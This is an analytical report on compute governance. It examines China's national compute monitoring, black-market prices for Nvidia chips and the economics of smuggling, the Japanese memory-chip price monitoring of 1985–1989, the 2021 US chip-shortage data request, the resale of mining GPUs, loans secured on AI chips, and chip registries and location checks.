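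The ministry announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). This does not mean that the government can see every chip. The planning agency's system covered about 70 per cent of China's AI compute in July, according to *十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026), a report by the state news agency 新华社. In late August it covered 1.45 million petaflops, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). A petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second, almost exactly the 16-bit speed of one H100. Internet Info Agency (2026) gives a national total of 2.4 million petaflops at the end of June, which puts the late-August share at about 60 per cent. The share probably fell because China's total had grown by half in six months.

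The equivalent of about 950,000 H100s was therefore outside the system, enough for 29 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP if the chips were in suitable clusters. The industry ministry's national total for June was 2.185 million petaflops, which differs from the other official count by more than 200,000 H100-equivalents. The government therefore does not yet have one agreed inventory of its chips.

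*全国一体化算力统筹迈出新步伐* (邵, 2026) reports that the ministry's system monitors the country's computing power in real time, and that officials can use the data to make policy and supervise the industry. The data would show them how much capacity exists and how much of it is in use. The marketplace also keeps a record of its customers, so if a developer split a large order among ten providers but bought from all of them through the marketplace, the whole order would appear in one set of records. However, officials present the system as a way to match supply with demand, not as a check on what people train.

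The glut gave data-centre owners a reason to cooperate with monitoring, since listing their idle chips might bring them customers. Owners with waiting lists gain nothing from listing. A glut can therefore make monitoring easier, at least when the monitor also helps owners find business.

That incentive may already be weakening. China's daily token use rose from about 1 trillion at the start of 2025 to 140 trillion in March 2026, according to the Fujian provincial government (2026). An executive at one operator told the state news agency that the network had raised utilisation from under 50 per cent to full capacity, and another centre reports nearly 100 per cent. Both businesses benefit from appearing busy, and neither figure covers the whole country.

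### Black-market prices in 2026

While operators were filling their idle centres, the best Nvidia chips became much more expensive in China. A server with eight B300s cost about 7 million yuan in April, up from 4 million in late 2025, according to the Reuters report *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026). By June the price was above 8 million yuan, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market*, a summary of a Financial Times investigation. Older chips rose in price too, with five-year-old A100 servers tripling to as much as $82,000, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026).

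Law enforcement was one cause. Singapore had arrested three people suspected of chip smuggling by July 2025, according to DIGITIMES. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas by a Texas company and its owner in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and Reuters' sources said black-market supply dried up afterwards. But Chinese customs officers were also holding up imports, Chinese AI companies needed more compute, and the two governments were still arguing over licensed H200 exports.

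Rents rose less than purchase prices. Pan and his colleagues put the top rent for a B300 server at 190,000 yuan a month, or about $4.76 per GPU-hour, close to the $4.55 on one Asian index in November 2025. At that rent, a buyer who paid 7 million yuan for a server would need 37 months to recover the price, even with free electricity. Chinese companies could still legally rent chips abroad at the time, which probably held rents down.

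The November rule closed off much of that alternative. Downing put the black-market price of a B300 rack at $2.8 million on 9 November, a week before the rule. On 26 November, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price. The two figures may describe different equipment, so they are only weak evidence that the rule raised prices.

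### What a diverted server earns

The gain from diverting a server to China is the difference between the two prices, minus transport, middlemen and the expected penalty:

expected gain = (1 − p) × (price gap − costs) − p × (US price + costs + fine)

Here p is the chance that the authorities catch the shipment, in which case the seller loses the server and pays a fine. The table assumes that transport and middlemen cost $50,000 per server and that the fine is twice the US price. The market prices come from Pan and colleagues and from Ferreira, with yuan converted at 6.83 to the dollar.

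| | Late 2025 | April 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price in China | $586,000 | $1,025,000 | up to $3,400,000 |
| Price in the US | $500,000 | $550,000 | about $620,000 |
| Price gap per server | $86,000 | $475,000 | up to $2,780,000 |
| Price gap per chip | $11,000 | $59,000 | up to $348,000 |
| **Chance of being caught at which the gain is zero** | **2%** | **20%** | **59%** |

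Between late 2025 and April 2026, the Chinese price rose 75 per cent while the US price hardly changed, so the gap between them grew more than fivefold. The Financial Times gives a lower US price, about $400,000, which would make April's gap wider. November's figures use the highest reported asking price, so a typical sale probably earned less.

A crackdown therefore partly undermines itself, because stopping some shipments makes the chips scarcer in China and raises the profit on those that get through. To deter a seller who cares only about money, the authorities would have had to catch one server in 50 in late 2025 and one in five by the following April. The threat of prison strengthens the deterrent, but mainly for people whom US or allied police can reach.

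A worldwide shortage should widen the price gap, because Chinese buyers who cannot find a legal seller bid against each other for the few chips that arrive. A worldwide glut should have the opposite effect. In 2024, when rents were also falling in the United States, Chinese data centres charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight restricted A100 chips, compared with about $10 in the US, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*.

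But a glut also leaves more owners with chips they want to sell. In November 2026 a surplus appeared near China while the gap between Chinese and US prices was at its widest. Owners who put B300s up for sale after the new rule needed buyers just as Shenzhen traders were asking several times the US price, though no public evidence shows that those chips went to China.

### How many chips reached China

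Extrapolating from known cases, the US think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the training compute China acquired that year, but the estimates range from 1 to 40 per cent.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher cumulative estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. The low end is fairly well supported, because indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. Court cases alone reveal little of the total. For example, at $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, the $160 million Texas case involved about 6,000 chips, or 1 per cent of the median.

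Smuggling was therefore substantial in 2024, when restricted chips were cheap to rent in China. Successful smuggling may even have caused the low prices. High prices in 2026 could likewise mean that fewer chips were getting through, but both estimates end before prices rose, so they cannot confirm this.

### Usable capacity

The idle data centres and the black market are consistent only if the idle chips are poor substitutes for the black-market ones. A company that could have trained its model on idle Chinese chips would not have paid a million dollars for a server with eight Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts Chinese compute in H100-equivalents but cautions that memory and software are also critical to a chip's usefulness.

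The industry ministry's growth figures imply that China had about 790 million trillion operations a second of AI compute in June 2025, equal to roughly 800,000 H100s. If three-quarters of that was idle, as Reuters' sources suggest, the idle chips could in theory have supported 18 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. But if all the chips were spread evenly over the 7,000 licensed centres, each centre would have the equivalent of 114 H100s and would need 70 years to complete a run of that size.

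China's data centres vary enormously in size, and China Mobile is planning several with at least 10,000 chips each. The national network can also combine small centres for customers who only want to run trained models. Slow links and incompatible software would make it much harder to train one large model across them.

Small centres still matter for less demanding work. In eight weeks, the average centre in this example could do the extra training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1, if its chips were as easy to use as DeepSeek's. A regulator worried about such work has to count small clusters too.

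The largest training runs depend on how many high-end chips one developer can use together, with fast links and compatible software. China's total AI compute grew 177 per cent in the year to June 2026, but a regulator would need to know the size and make-up of individual clusters to tell how many more developers could train at 10^26 FLOP.

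## The memory-chip glut and shortage of 1985 to 1989

Japan's monitoring of memory-chip exports is the closest historical case of a government collecting data on chips during both a glut and a shortage. China's system for monitoring its data centres is too new to have been through a full market cycle. The Japanese monitoring began in 1986 under an agreement with the United States, and the market went from a glut to a severe shortage in about 18 months. However, the officials were tracking prices and output and were not concerned with who used the chips.

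### The collapse of 1985

Most of the chips in dispute were DRAMs (dynamic random-access memories), which hold the data a computer is working on. One company's DRAM was as good as another's, so manufacturers competed mainly on price. Developing a new chip cost a lot, but making each extra copy cost very little, so manufacturers kept their factories running and cut prices when demand fell.

*Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) reports that the price of a 64-kilobit (64K) DRAM fell from about $3.00 in early 1984 to $0.75 in mid-1985. The price of the newer 256K chip fell from $31 to $3. US microcomputer shipments grew fivefold in three years, then dropped 8 per cent in 1985, while chip inventories stayed high.

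American companies that sold chips on the open market were soon using less than 45 per cent of their capacity, and all except Texas Instruments and Micron stopped making DRAMs. Japanese manufacturers lost money too, but their close ties to banks helped them keep producing and investing.

American chipmakers accused their Japanese competitors of dumping, which here meant selling chips in the United States below a "fair value" that the Commerce Department calculated from production costs. Micron filed a complaint about 64K DRAMs in June 1985. Three other companies then filed one about EPROMs, which keep their contents when the power is off. In December, Commerce opened its own case on DRAMs of 256K and above.

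The US Commerce Department concluded that the fair value of Japanese 64K chips was on average 21 per cent above their actual price. Its preliminary figures were 40 per cent for the larger DRAMs and 188 per cent for one company's EPROMs.

These figures are weak evidence that Japanese companies were trying to drive out their competitors. Fair value included a profit of at least 8 per cent, and the one company that supplied verifiable profit figures had earned more than that on its 64K chips in early 1985. In *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy*, Flamm (1993) uses a model of the industry to show that prices can fall below average cost for part of a chip's life under ordinary competition. Japan's share of the US DRAM market had also fallen, from 29 per cent in 1983 to 13.5 per cent in 1985.

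### Price floors, licences and forecasts

Japan settled to avoid the duties. Under the agreement of September 1986, Commerce suspended the cases on EPROMs and the larger DRAMs and set a minimum US price for each Japanese company every quarter. The minimums varied by company so that efficient manufacturers could charge less.

Commerce based each floor on costs from two quarters earlier, and chip costs can fall a lot in that time. According to a rule of thumb that Flamm cites, the cost of making a chip falls 28 per cent each time a manufacturer's cumulative output doubles. If cumulative output doubled in those two quarters and Commerce made no allowance for it, the floor would be 39 per cent above the current cost. The first floors nearly doubled the US price of a 256K DRAM within weeks, and American computer makers complained at once.

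Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) was responsible for the monitoring. The agreement, reproduced in GATT's *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States* (1986), required exporters to give MITI their costs and prices for each product. (GATT, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, was the forerunner of the World Trade Organization.) MITI had to take "appropriate actions" to stop sales below fair value for chips going to the United States, but it only had to monitor prices "as appropriate" for chips going anywhere else.

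American negotiators nevertheless believed that Japan had promised to prevent dumping everywhere. Price floors that applied only in the United States would have raised chip prices for American computer makers, while American chipmakers still faced cheap Japanese chips in every other market. A secret letter also stated an expectation that foreign companies would get slightly more than 20 per cent of the Japanese market within five years.

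MITI had no legal power to set export prices, but it controlled export licences, which Japan already required for chips to keep advanced technology from communist countries. According to GATT's *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), the report of a panel that examined the agreement, MITI began using the licence system to check prices in November 1986. In January 1987 it lowered the licensing threshold from ¥1 million to ¥50,000 per shipment. Applications almost doubled, and some took several months to process. The price checks covered countries that bought 97 per cent of Japan's chip exports.

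MITI also surveyed manufacturers and large users every quarter and published a forecast of supply and demand. The forecasts were not binding, and Japan told the panel that the government did not assign production volumes to companies. But MITI expected manufacturers to bring their output "almost in line with the forecasts".

### Leaks and tariffs

While chips were plentiful, many sellers ignored the price guidelines. Each manufacturer gained if its competitors restricted their sales, but it gained even more if it didn't restrict its own. Grey-market traders, who worked outside the manufacturers' own sales channels, bought cheap chips in Asia. According to stories that Irwin repeats, some flew them to Canada or Mexico and drove them over the US border. A car boot held about 25,000 chips, so a price difference of $2 was worth $50,000 a trip.

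The penalties were small by comparison. A company that gave MITI false data risked a fine of up to ¥200,000, about $1,400 at the time, although the law also allowed six months' imprisonment. The Japanese subsidiary of Texas Instruments, an American firm that the agreement was supposed to help, was reportedly one of the least cooperative companies.

In February 1987 MITI told manufacturers to cut output by about 10 per cent. Micron thought the cut was too small, while the US industry association accused MITI of creating artificial shortages. The association wanted Japanese companies to raise prices without reducing sales, which was hardly possible in a glut. Clyde Prestowitz, a Commerce official who had pushed for the government's own dumping case, later wrote that the agreement amounted to asking Japan for "a government-led cartel".

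The US government looked for proof that Japanese firms were dumping chips in other countries. In March 1987 the Central Intelligence Agency lured sales agents of the Japanese manufacturer Oki into selling DRAMs below the floor price in Hong Kong, and American officials showed the invoices to Japanese negotiators.

On 17 April President Reagan imposed 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. In his proclamation (Reagan Library, 1987), he found that Japan's monitoring of costs and export prices had failed to prevent dumping. The administration attributed $135 million to dumping in other countries and $165 million to lack of progress in opening the Japanese market.

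In June Reagan announced in his *Statement on Japan-United States Semiconductor Trade* that DRAM exporters' compliance with fair value had risen from 59 to 85 per cent, which closed 63 per cent of the gap to full compliance. He lifted the tariffs on $51 million of goods, the same share of the $81 million in dumping sanctions that DRAMs accounted for. In November the administration lifted all the remaining dumping sanctions.

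The improvement by June came before the market tightened, so the tariffs and the output cuts probably contributed to it. By November demand was recovering, and the effect of these measures by then cannot be separated from the market's.

### The shortage of 1988

By early 1988, American and European buyers could not get enough DRAMs. According to Irwin, the price of a 256K chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, when it would normally have fallen steeply. Flamm reports that spot prices roughly quadrupled in the first months of 1988. Large customers in Japan, however, paid much the same as before.

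Computer makers suffered most. Chips made up 15 per cent of the value of their output in 1986, and their industry was more than twice the size of the American chip industry. Irwin cites a rough estimate that the agreement cost American buyers $1.2 billion, while American chipmakers gained $260 million and foreign ones $835 million. Another rough estimate is that the agreement eliminated one job in computer manufacturing for every job it saved in DRAM production.

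In 1989 IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed a group to oppose the agreement, and the two governments dropped the price floors when they renegotiated it in 1991.

One good reply, in a defence of the agreement published by Tech Monitor, was that prices in 1988 were well above the floors, so abolishing the agreement would not have produced any more chips. Flamm's data confirm the point about prices. From late 1987 to late 1989, US contract prices for 256K DRAMs were above his estimates of the average floor.

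But the floors were only one part of the scheme. MITI had also pressed manufacturers to hold back production in 1987 and reportedly continued to guide their investment in new factories into 1988. Any capacity that manufacturers did not add in 1987 would have been unavailable during the 1988 shortage, even if MITI had withdrawn all its guidance by then.

EPROMs had price floors too, but their prices did not jump. According to Irwin, Japanese companies could not raise EPROM prices much because American manufacturers had stayed in that market. In DRAMs, Japanese companies had made 82 per cent of the world's 256K chips in 1986 and nearly all the newer 1-megabit ones. Demand for the two products may also have grown at different rates, but the comparison suggests that price floors alone did not cause the DRAM shortage.

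### Had monitoring become a cartel?

Flamm considers three explanations for the high prices, and all three could be partly true. Manufacturers may have underestimated demand and overestimated how quickly they could raise output. The government's guidance may have cut production and investment. The manufacturers may also have colluded, with or without help from the monitoring system.

American chipmakers blamed the shortage on collusion among Japanese companies, which they thought would have happened without the agreement. They believed Japanese companies had sold below cost until their American competitors left the market and were now profiting from it. David Yoffie, a Harvard professor who soon afterwards joined Intel's board, argued in 1988 that the shortage showed the danger of letting dumping destroy domestic suppliers. The industry's analysts added that Japanese companies had started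 coordinating production in 1985, before the agreement.

Flamm replies that those cuts followed pressure from Japanese politicians, who wanted to calm the trade dispute. In 1981, without such pressure, NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu had tried to freeze their output of 64K DRAMs, but the attempt collapsed when two smaller competitors announced increases. Export restraint held only after MITI intervened in early 1982. On this evidence, Japanese manufacturers could not sustain a cartel without their government's help.

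In 1988 the factories were running close to capacity, so high prices did not require collusion. Collusion looks more likely in 1989, when demand weakened but prices stayed above the floors while Toshiba, Hitachi and Mitsubishi each cut production by about 10 per cent. By then the government had publicly given up production controls. One executive told Flamm that if he lowered his prices, a nearby rival would do the same.

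Flamm also interviewed someone who had attended informal meetings of managers from the main manufacturers. The witness said that no officials were present and that each company had printouts of the others' output and capacity for every product. This account comes from one unnamed person, and Flamm had no data on profit margins to test for collusion. The five largest Japanese manufacturers' share of 1-megabit production also fell from 78 per cent in 1987 to 45 per cent in 1989, which should have made a cartel harder to maintain. Flamm cautiously concludes that the agreement was at least a catalyst for the companies' move towards sharing the market.

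The European Community had already challenged the scheme at GATT, arguing that MITI's control of production and prices had raised what European buyers paid. Japan answered that companies set their own prices for commercial reasons and that MITI's requests had no legal force. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled that MITI's monitoring of exports to other countries broke the rules against restricting the quantity of trade. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan, U.S. to Discuss GATT Chip Ruling*, the deputy US trade representative stressed that the panel objected to the measures "in their totality".

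Japan had separated licence decisions from price checks in November 1987. After the ruling, it also agreed to collect prices only after the chips had left the country (Raghavan, 1989, *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*). Officials could then no longer hold up a shipment because of its price. But the managers' meetings that Flamm's witness described continued until at least 1990, so these changes did not stop the companies from exchanging information.

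### Lessons for compute governance

A cloud provider with idle chips has much the same motive to evade KYC rules as Japanese manufacturers had to evade the price floors. The temptation may be harder for cloud providers to resist. Manufacturers gained as a group from higher prices, so they had a reason to follow MITI once they expected their competitors to do so. Cloud providers gain nothing as a group from turning customers away, since this reduces demand for their chips.

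During the shortage, exporters easily obeyed the price floors because buyers were already paying more than the minimum. Similarly, a regulator who sees few violations of a KYC rule when chips are scarce should not assume that providers will follow it in a glut.

The cartel dispute matters most for compute monitoring, because a few companies own most of the world's AI compute. The printouts listed each company's output and capacity, which competitors would need to keep prices high. A regulator looking for large training runs mainly needs to know who the customers are and how much compute they use. But a register of chips would also reveal each provider's capacity, so the regulator would have to keep each company's figures from its competitors, especially in a shortage, when providers could use them to agree on how slowly to expand.

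A rule on prices is also easier to check than a rule on use. The Hong Kong invoices were enough to show that Oki's agents had sold below the floor, but an invoice for cloud computing does not show what the customer did with the chips.

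## The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 and the surplus of graphics cards that followed

Japan's trade ministry could hold up a shipment until the exporter disclosed its prices, but the US Commerce Department started with a voluntary questionnaire when it wanted data on the chip shortage in 2021.

Before the chip shortage began in 2020, chipmakers were already struggling to get equipment for making older kinds of chip, and electric cars and 5G were raising demand, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*. The pandemic then increased sales of electronics, while factory fires, winter storms and Covid shutdowns cut supply. Carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer cars in 2021 than expected, according to the department's announcement of the results. Many of the scarcest chips were old, simple designs unrelated to AI.

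### The information request of September 2021

*White House weighs invoking defense law to get chip data* (Leonard, 2021) reports that the Commerce Department had spent months asking companies how they allocated chips, and that many had refused to hand over business data. Suppliers suspected customers of ordering two or three times what they needed, while customers complained that suppliers delivered half of what they had promised.

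The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) gave companies 45 days to answer. It asked chipmakers about their stocks, delivery times and spare capacity, and how they divided chips among customers when they could not serve everyone. For the products with the largest backlogs, it also asked for the top three customers and each one's share of sales. It asked buyers which chips were hardest to get, how many they would buy in the next six months if supply were unlimited, and how many they expected to receive.

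The customer names were important for finding false demand. If a carmaker needs a million chips but orders a million from each of three suppliers, its demand appears to be three million. Officials can detect the duplicate orders only by comparing the suppliers' order books customer by customer.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies that she might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president broad power over industry in a crisis. "If they don't comply, then they'll leave me no choice," she told Leonard.

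On the day of the deadline, Raimondo said the head of every major chipmaker had promised her the data, Bloomberg reported. The government's website then listed submissions from only 23 companies, according to Caixin's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021). The total later passed 150 and included nearly all the major chipmakers.

Several of the most important companies left out the names of their customers. TSMC's public form also omitted its inventories and main bottlenecks. It filed two confidential documents too, but said they contained no customer-specific information. Samsung cited its contracts and said it had consulted the department before withholding customer information. A source quoted by eeNews Analog feared that a leak would make it easy for a client to play one chipmaker off against another.

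### What the answers were worth

The department's best-known finding was that the median buyer's inventory had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. The figure is correct, but it comes from only 25 buyers, according to Knight's *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*, and covers 160 components that companies had named as the hardest to buy, according to Electronic Design's *U.S. Warns Chip Shortage to Last Into Late 2022 as Inventories Dip*. Companies naturally had small stocks of the parts they could not get, so the median shows how bad the worst shortages were but is weak evidence about chips in general.

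The department also learned that factories were running at over 90 per cent of capacity, and that the main bottleneck was in making the silicon wafers that carry the chips. It identified the types of chip in shortest supply, which helped it decide which companies to bring together. Buyers had good reason to explain their problems in detail because they wanted help.

The shortage was real, but the main participants also had reason to exaggerate it. Chipmakers wanted subsidies for new factories, buyers wanted more chips, and the Biden administration wanted Congress to approve $52 billion for the industry. The Commerce Department used its findings to argue for that money.

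The request was much less useful for finding hoarders. Asia Business Daily's *Inventory Drops to 5 Days* reports that it produced no evidence of hoarding, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because major suppliers had withheld the names needed to check. A buyer with a secret stockpile could also ignore the request. The department promised to pursue companies that had not replied or had given too little detail, but it does not appear to have used the Defense Production Act against them.

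Compute monitoring depends on the same customer information that chipmakers refused to give. A regulator could learn from a similar survey that data centres were full and still not know who was using them. The results might also come too late, since Commerce took four months from sending out the questions to publish its results, and a developer with a large cluster could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in that time.

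### Brokers, fraud and counterfeits

Buyers who could not get chips from manufacturers or their authorised distributors turned to brokers. Smith, a large independent distributor, more than doubled its revenue to $3.4 billion in 2021 and gained 44 per cent more customers (Smith 2022). Higher prices probably explain part of the revenue growth, but not the new customers.

Chinese regulators fined three sellers of car chips a total of 2.5 million yuan for markups of up to 40 times the purchase price, according to Xinhua's *Chinese regulator fines auto-chip dealers for price gouging* (2021). The normal markup was 7 to 10 per cent.

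Fraud increased too. ERAI, a US company that collects reports of fraud and fake parts, recorded 101 cases in 2021 in which buyers wired money for chips that never arrived. Lee (2022) reports that ERAI recorded 70 cases in 2020 and 17 cases five years before.

Reports of counterfeit and defective parts instead fell from 963 in 2019 to 463 in 2020 and 504 in 2021, when the shortage was severe, then rose to 768 in 2022, according to Akhoundov's *2022 Annual Report*. Akhoundov gives the last increase as 35 per cent, which implies about 570 reports for 2021, so ERAI may have added some late reports to that year's count.

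Akhoundov's *2023 Annual Report* attributes the dip to pandemic shutdowns, which would have disrupted counterfeiters too. Reporting is also voluntary, and factories desperate for parts may have tested them less carefully. The link with scarcity is clearer for capacitors. ERAI received 165 reports about them during a capacitor shortage in 2019 and only six in 2024, according to Supply Chain Connect's *ERAI’s Annual Counterfeit Parts Report* (2025).

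Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* suggests that counterfeits are a minor concern for AI chips, which are harder to fake. The growth of brokers is more relevant, because each one adds a sale that the manufacturer may never hear about. Yet independent distributors also submitted 63.5 per cent of the reports ERAI received in 2023, while manufacturers of chips and equipment submitted under 4 per cent. A regulator trying to trace resold AI chips would need the brokers' cooperation, because brokers see goods that the manufacturers have lost track of.

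### The miners' graphics cards

Cryptocurrency miners were using many of the graphics cards that gamers could not find in 2021. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, paid people to do huge numbers of calculations that secured its records, and graphics cards did this well. On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, and people mining with graphics cards immediately lost their main source of mining income.

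Nobody counted them, but the network's total speed gives a rough idea:

number of cards = network's calculations per second ÷ calculations per second per card

Shortly before the switch, Ethereum miners were making about 900 trillion of these calculations a second. An Nvidia RTX 3080, a popular high-end card, could make about 100 million a second, so the network had the power of roughly 9 million such cards. The actual number of cards was probably higher because many miners used slower ones, although some used specialised machines instead.

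An RTX 3080 cost $699 at launch in 2020. Second-hand cards sold for more than twice that at times in 2021, and for less than the launch price by September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using miners. Much of the drop in price came before that change, because cryptocurrency prices had collapsed and miners knew the date was approaching. Nvidia took charges of about $1.3 billion, mainly for excess stock, in the quarter that ended in July 2022. Its gaming revenue was 33 per cent lower than a year earlier in that quarter and 51 per cent lower in the next.

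A similar slump had followed the fall in cryptocurrency prices in 2018. Nvidia's charge for surplus chips was only $57 million in the autumn of that year, but its gaming revenue then fell 45 per cent. Miners in 2018 could keep their cards and wait for coin prices to recover, which eventually happened. After September 2022, the coins that people could still mine with graphics cards were far too small to support all the equipment, so owners had more reason to sell.

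Nvidia itself did not know how many of its cards miners had. It told investors in 2022 that it could not accurately quantify how much the decline in mining had reduced demand. The Securities and Exchange Commission had fined it $5.5 million that May for failing to disclose how much mining had contributed to its growth in its 2018 financial year. Nvidia sold most of its gaming chips to companies that built the cards and passed them on to shops, so its sales records did not identify the final users.

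Mass resale made such records even less useful. A mine with 5,000 cards had one owner, one address and a large electricity bill, but once the cards were sold online, they could have 5,000 owners, and any record of the original buyer would no longer show who owned them.

This scattering has an advantage for AI governance. In separate homes, with 10 gigabytes of memory each and ordinary broadband between them, 9 million RTX 3080s are nearly useless for a large training run, even though in theory they can do as many 16-bit operations a second as about half a million H100s. The greater risk is a buyer who collects cheap hardware in one place. A slump can turn an obscure owner into a major cloud company, as happened with CoreWeave, which began as an Ethereum miner in 2017 and moved into renting out GPUs after the 2018 crash.

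### Loans secured on AI chips

Gamers usually owned their graphics cards outright, but lenders have a claim on many of the chips in AI data centres and can take them if the borrower stops paying. In August 2026 Nvidia announced preliminary agreements with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion over time, according to Makhana Mornings' *Who carries the risk when AI chips are financed?* (2026).

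These loans became harder to get in the autumn. The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* linked new doubts about them to higher interest rates and growing investor scepticism. In November, banks demanded higher returns and stricter proof of income from AI borrowers, even when a hyperscaler guaranteed repayment, according to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a Reuters report. El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026) reports that the November rule on remote access had made banks in Asia more cautious too.

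The share of the price that a bank will lend affects the bank's risk and who can buy chips. Suppose a neocloud wants a $1 billion cluster. If the bank lends 80 per cent, the neocloud needs $200 million of its own money, but at 50 per cent it needs $500 million, which many small companies could not raise.

Suppose the cluster loses 43 per cent of its value, the same percentage by which one-year H100 rents fell between late 2023 and October 2025, and the borrower fails before repaying any of the loan. The bank can sell the chips for $570 million, so it loses $230 million on the larger loan and nothing on the smaller one. Cautious lending reduces the losses from a glut. It also leaves more of the new chips to the hyperscalers, which are easier to monitor.

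### Who would take over the chips

Lenders have already planned for a default by xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, which borrowed $5 billion in June 2025. If xAI defaults, they can take over Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis, and rent it to other AI companies until they recover their money (McNulty, 2026, *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*). An investment firm such as Apollo could then end up running a cloud business.

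Nvidia might also have to repay loans as a guarantor. It has promised to guarantee $105 billion for an OpenAI campus in Ohio, though the guarantee starts only once the financing, land, power and purchase of compute are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). A guarantor that repays a loan can usually take over the lender's claims.

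Running a cluster is difficult. McNulty cites a failure rate of about 9 per cent a year for data-centre GPUs, which for Colossus would mean around 50 failures a day. If the engineers leave when the borrower fails, the cluster quickly loses value. The parts are also hard to sell. A graphics card fits into a home computer, whereas a server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and needs up to 10 kilowatts of power. Nvidia's newest systems fill a whole rack and need liquid cooling.

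A failed neocloud's chips would therefore often stay in place under a new operator, which makes them easier to track than the miners' cards. But owners can still sell individual servers through brokers, and high black-market prices in China give them a reason to do so.

Customer records are less likely to survive. Lenders often take a claim on the customer contracts as well as the chips, so they would learn who the direct customers were. But usage records, identity checks and the names of subtenants belong to the failed company, and no general US rule requires it to pass them on. Even the record-keeping duty in the 2024 draft KYC rule would be hard to enforce against a company with no staff. A new operator with an empty cluster and a loan to recover would also be under pressure to accept customers quickly.

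Lenders could fill part of the gap. They want to know that the chips they finance exist and have not moved, so they have a commercial reason to record serial numbers and inspect sites. They care much less about how customers use the chips, as long as the customers pay.

### Registries and location checks

If manufacturers, sellers and resellers had to report every transfer to a chip registry, as Sastry and colleagues discuss, a regulator could follow a chip from a failed neocloud to its next owner. The workload would be considerable even without bankruptcies, because a cluster the size of Colossus would need about 18,000 replacement chips a year. In a glut, the workload would rise sharply when many of the companies responsible for reporting were short of money. A regulator could make compliance more likely by requiring the buyer to register to get repairs or software updates from the manufacturer,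 since the buyer will still be in business.

A location check uses the time a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, so that another chip cannot reply in its place. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

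If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. Companies could use checks like this to do the tracking that the Chip Security Act would require.

Location checks would detect a server that moved abroad and went back online. They would miss a change of owner inside the same building, as well as a customer using the chips from another country. They also cannot locate a chip that is switched off, which matters more in a glut. A regulator could not distinguish servers awaiting a bankruptcy sale from servers on their way to a smuggler without sending someone to the warehouse. With a registry, the inspector would at least know which warehouse to visit.
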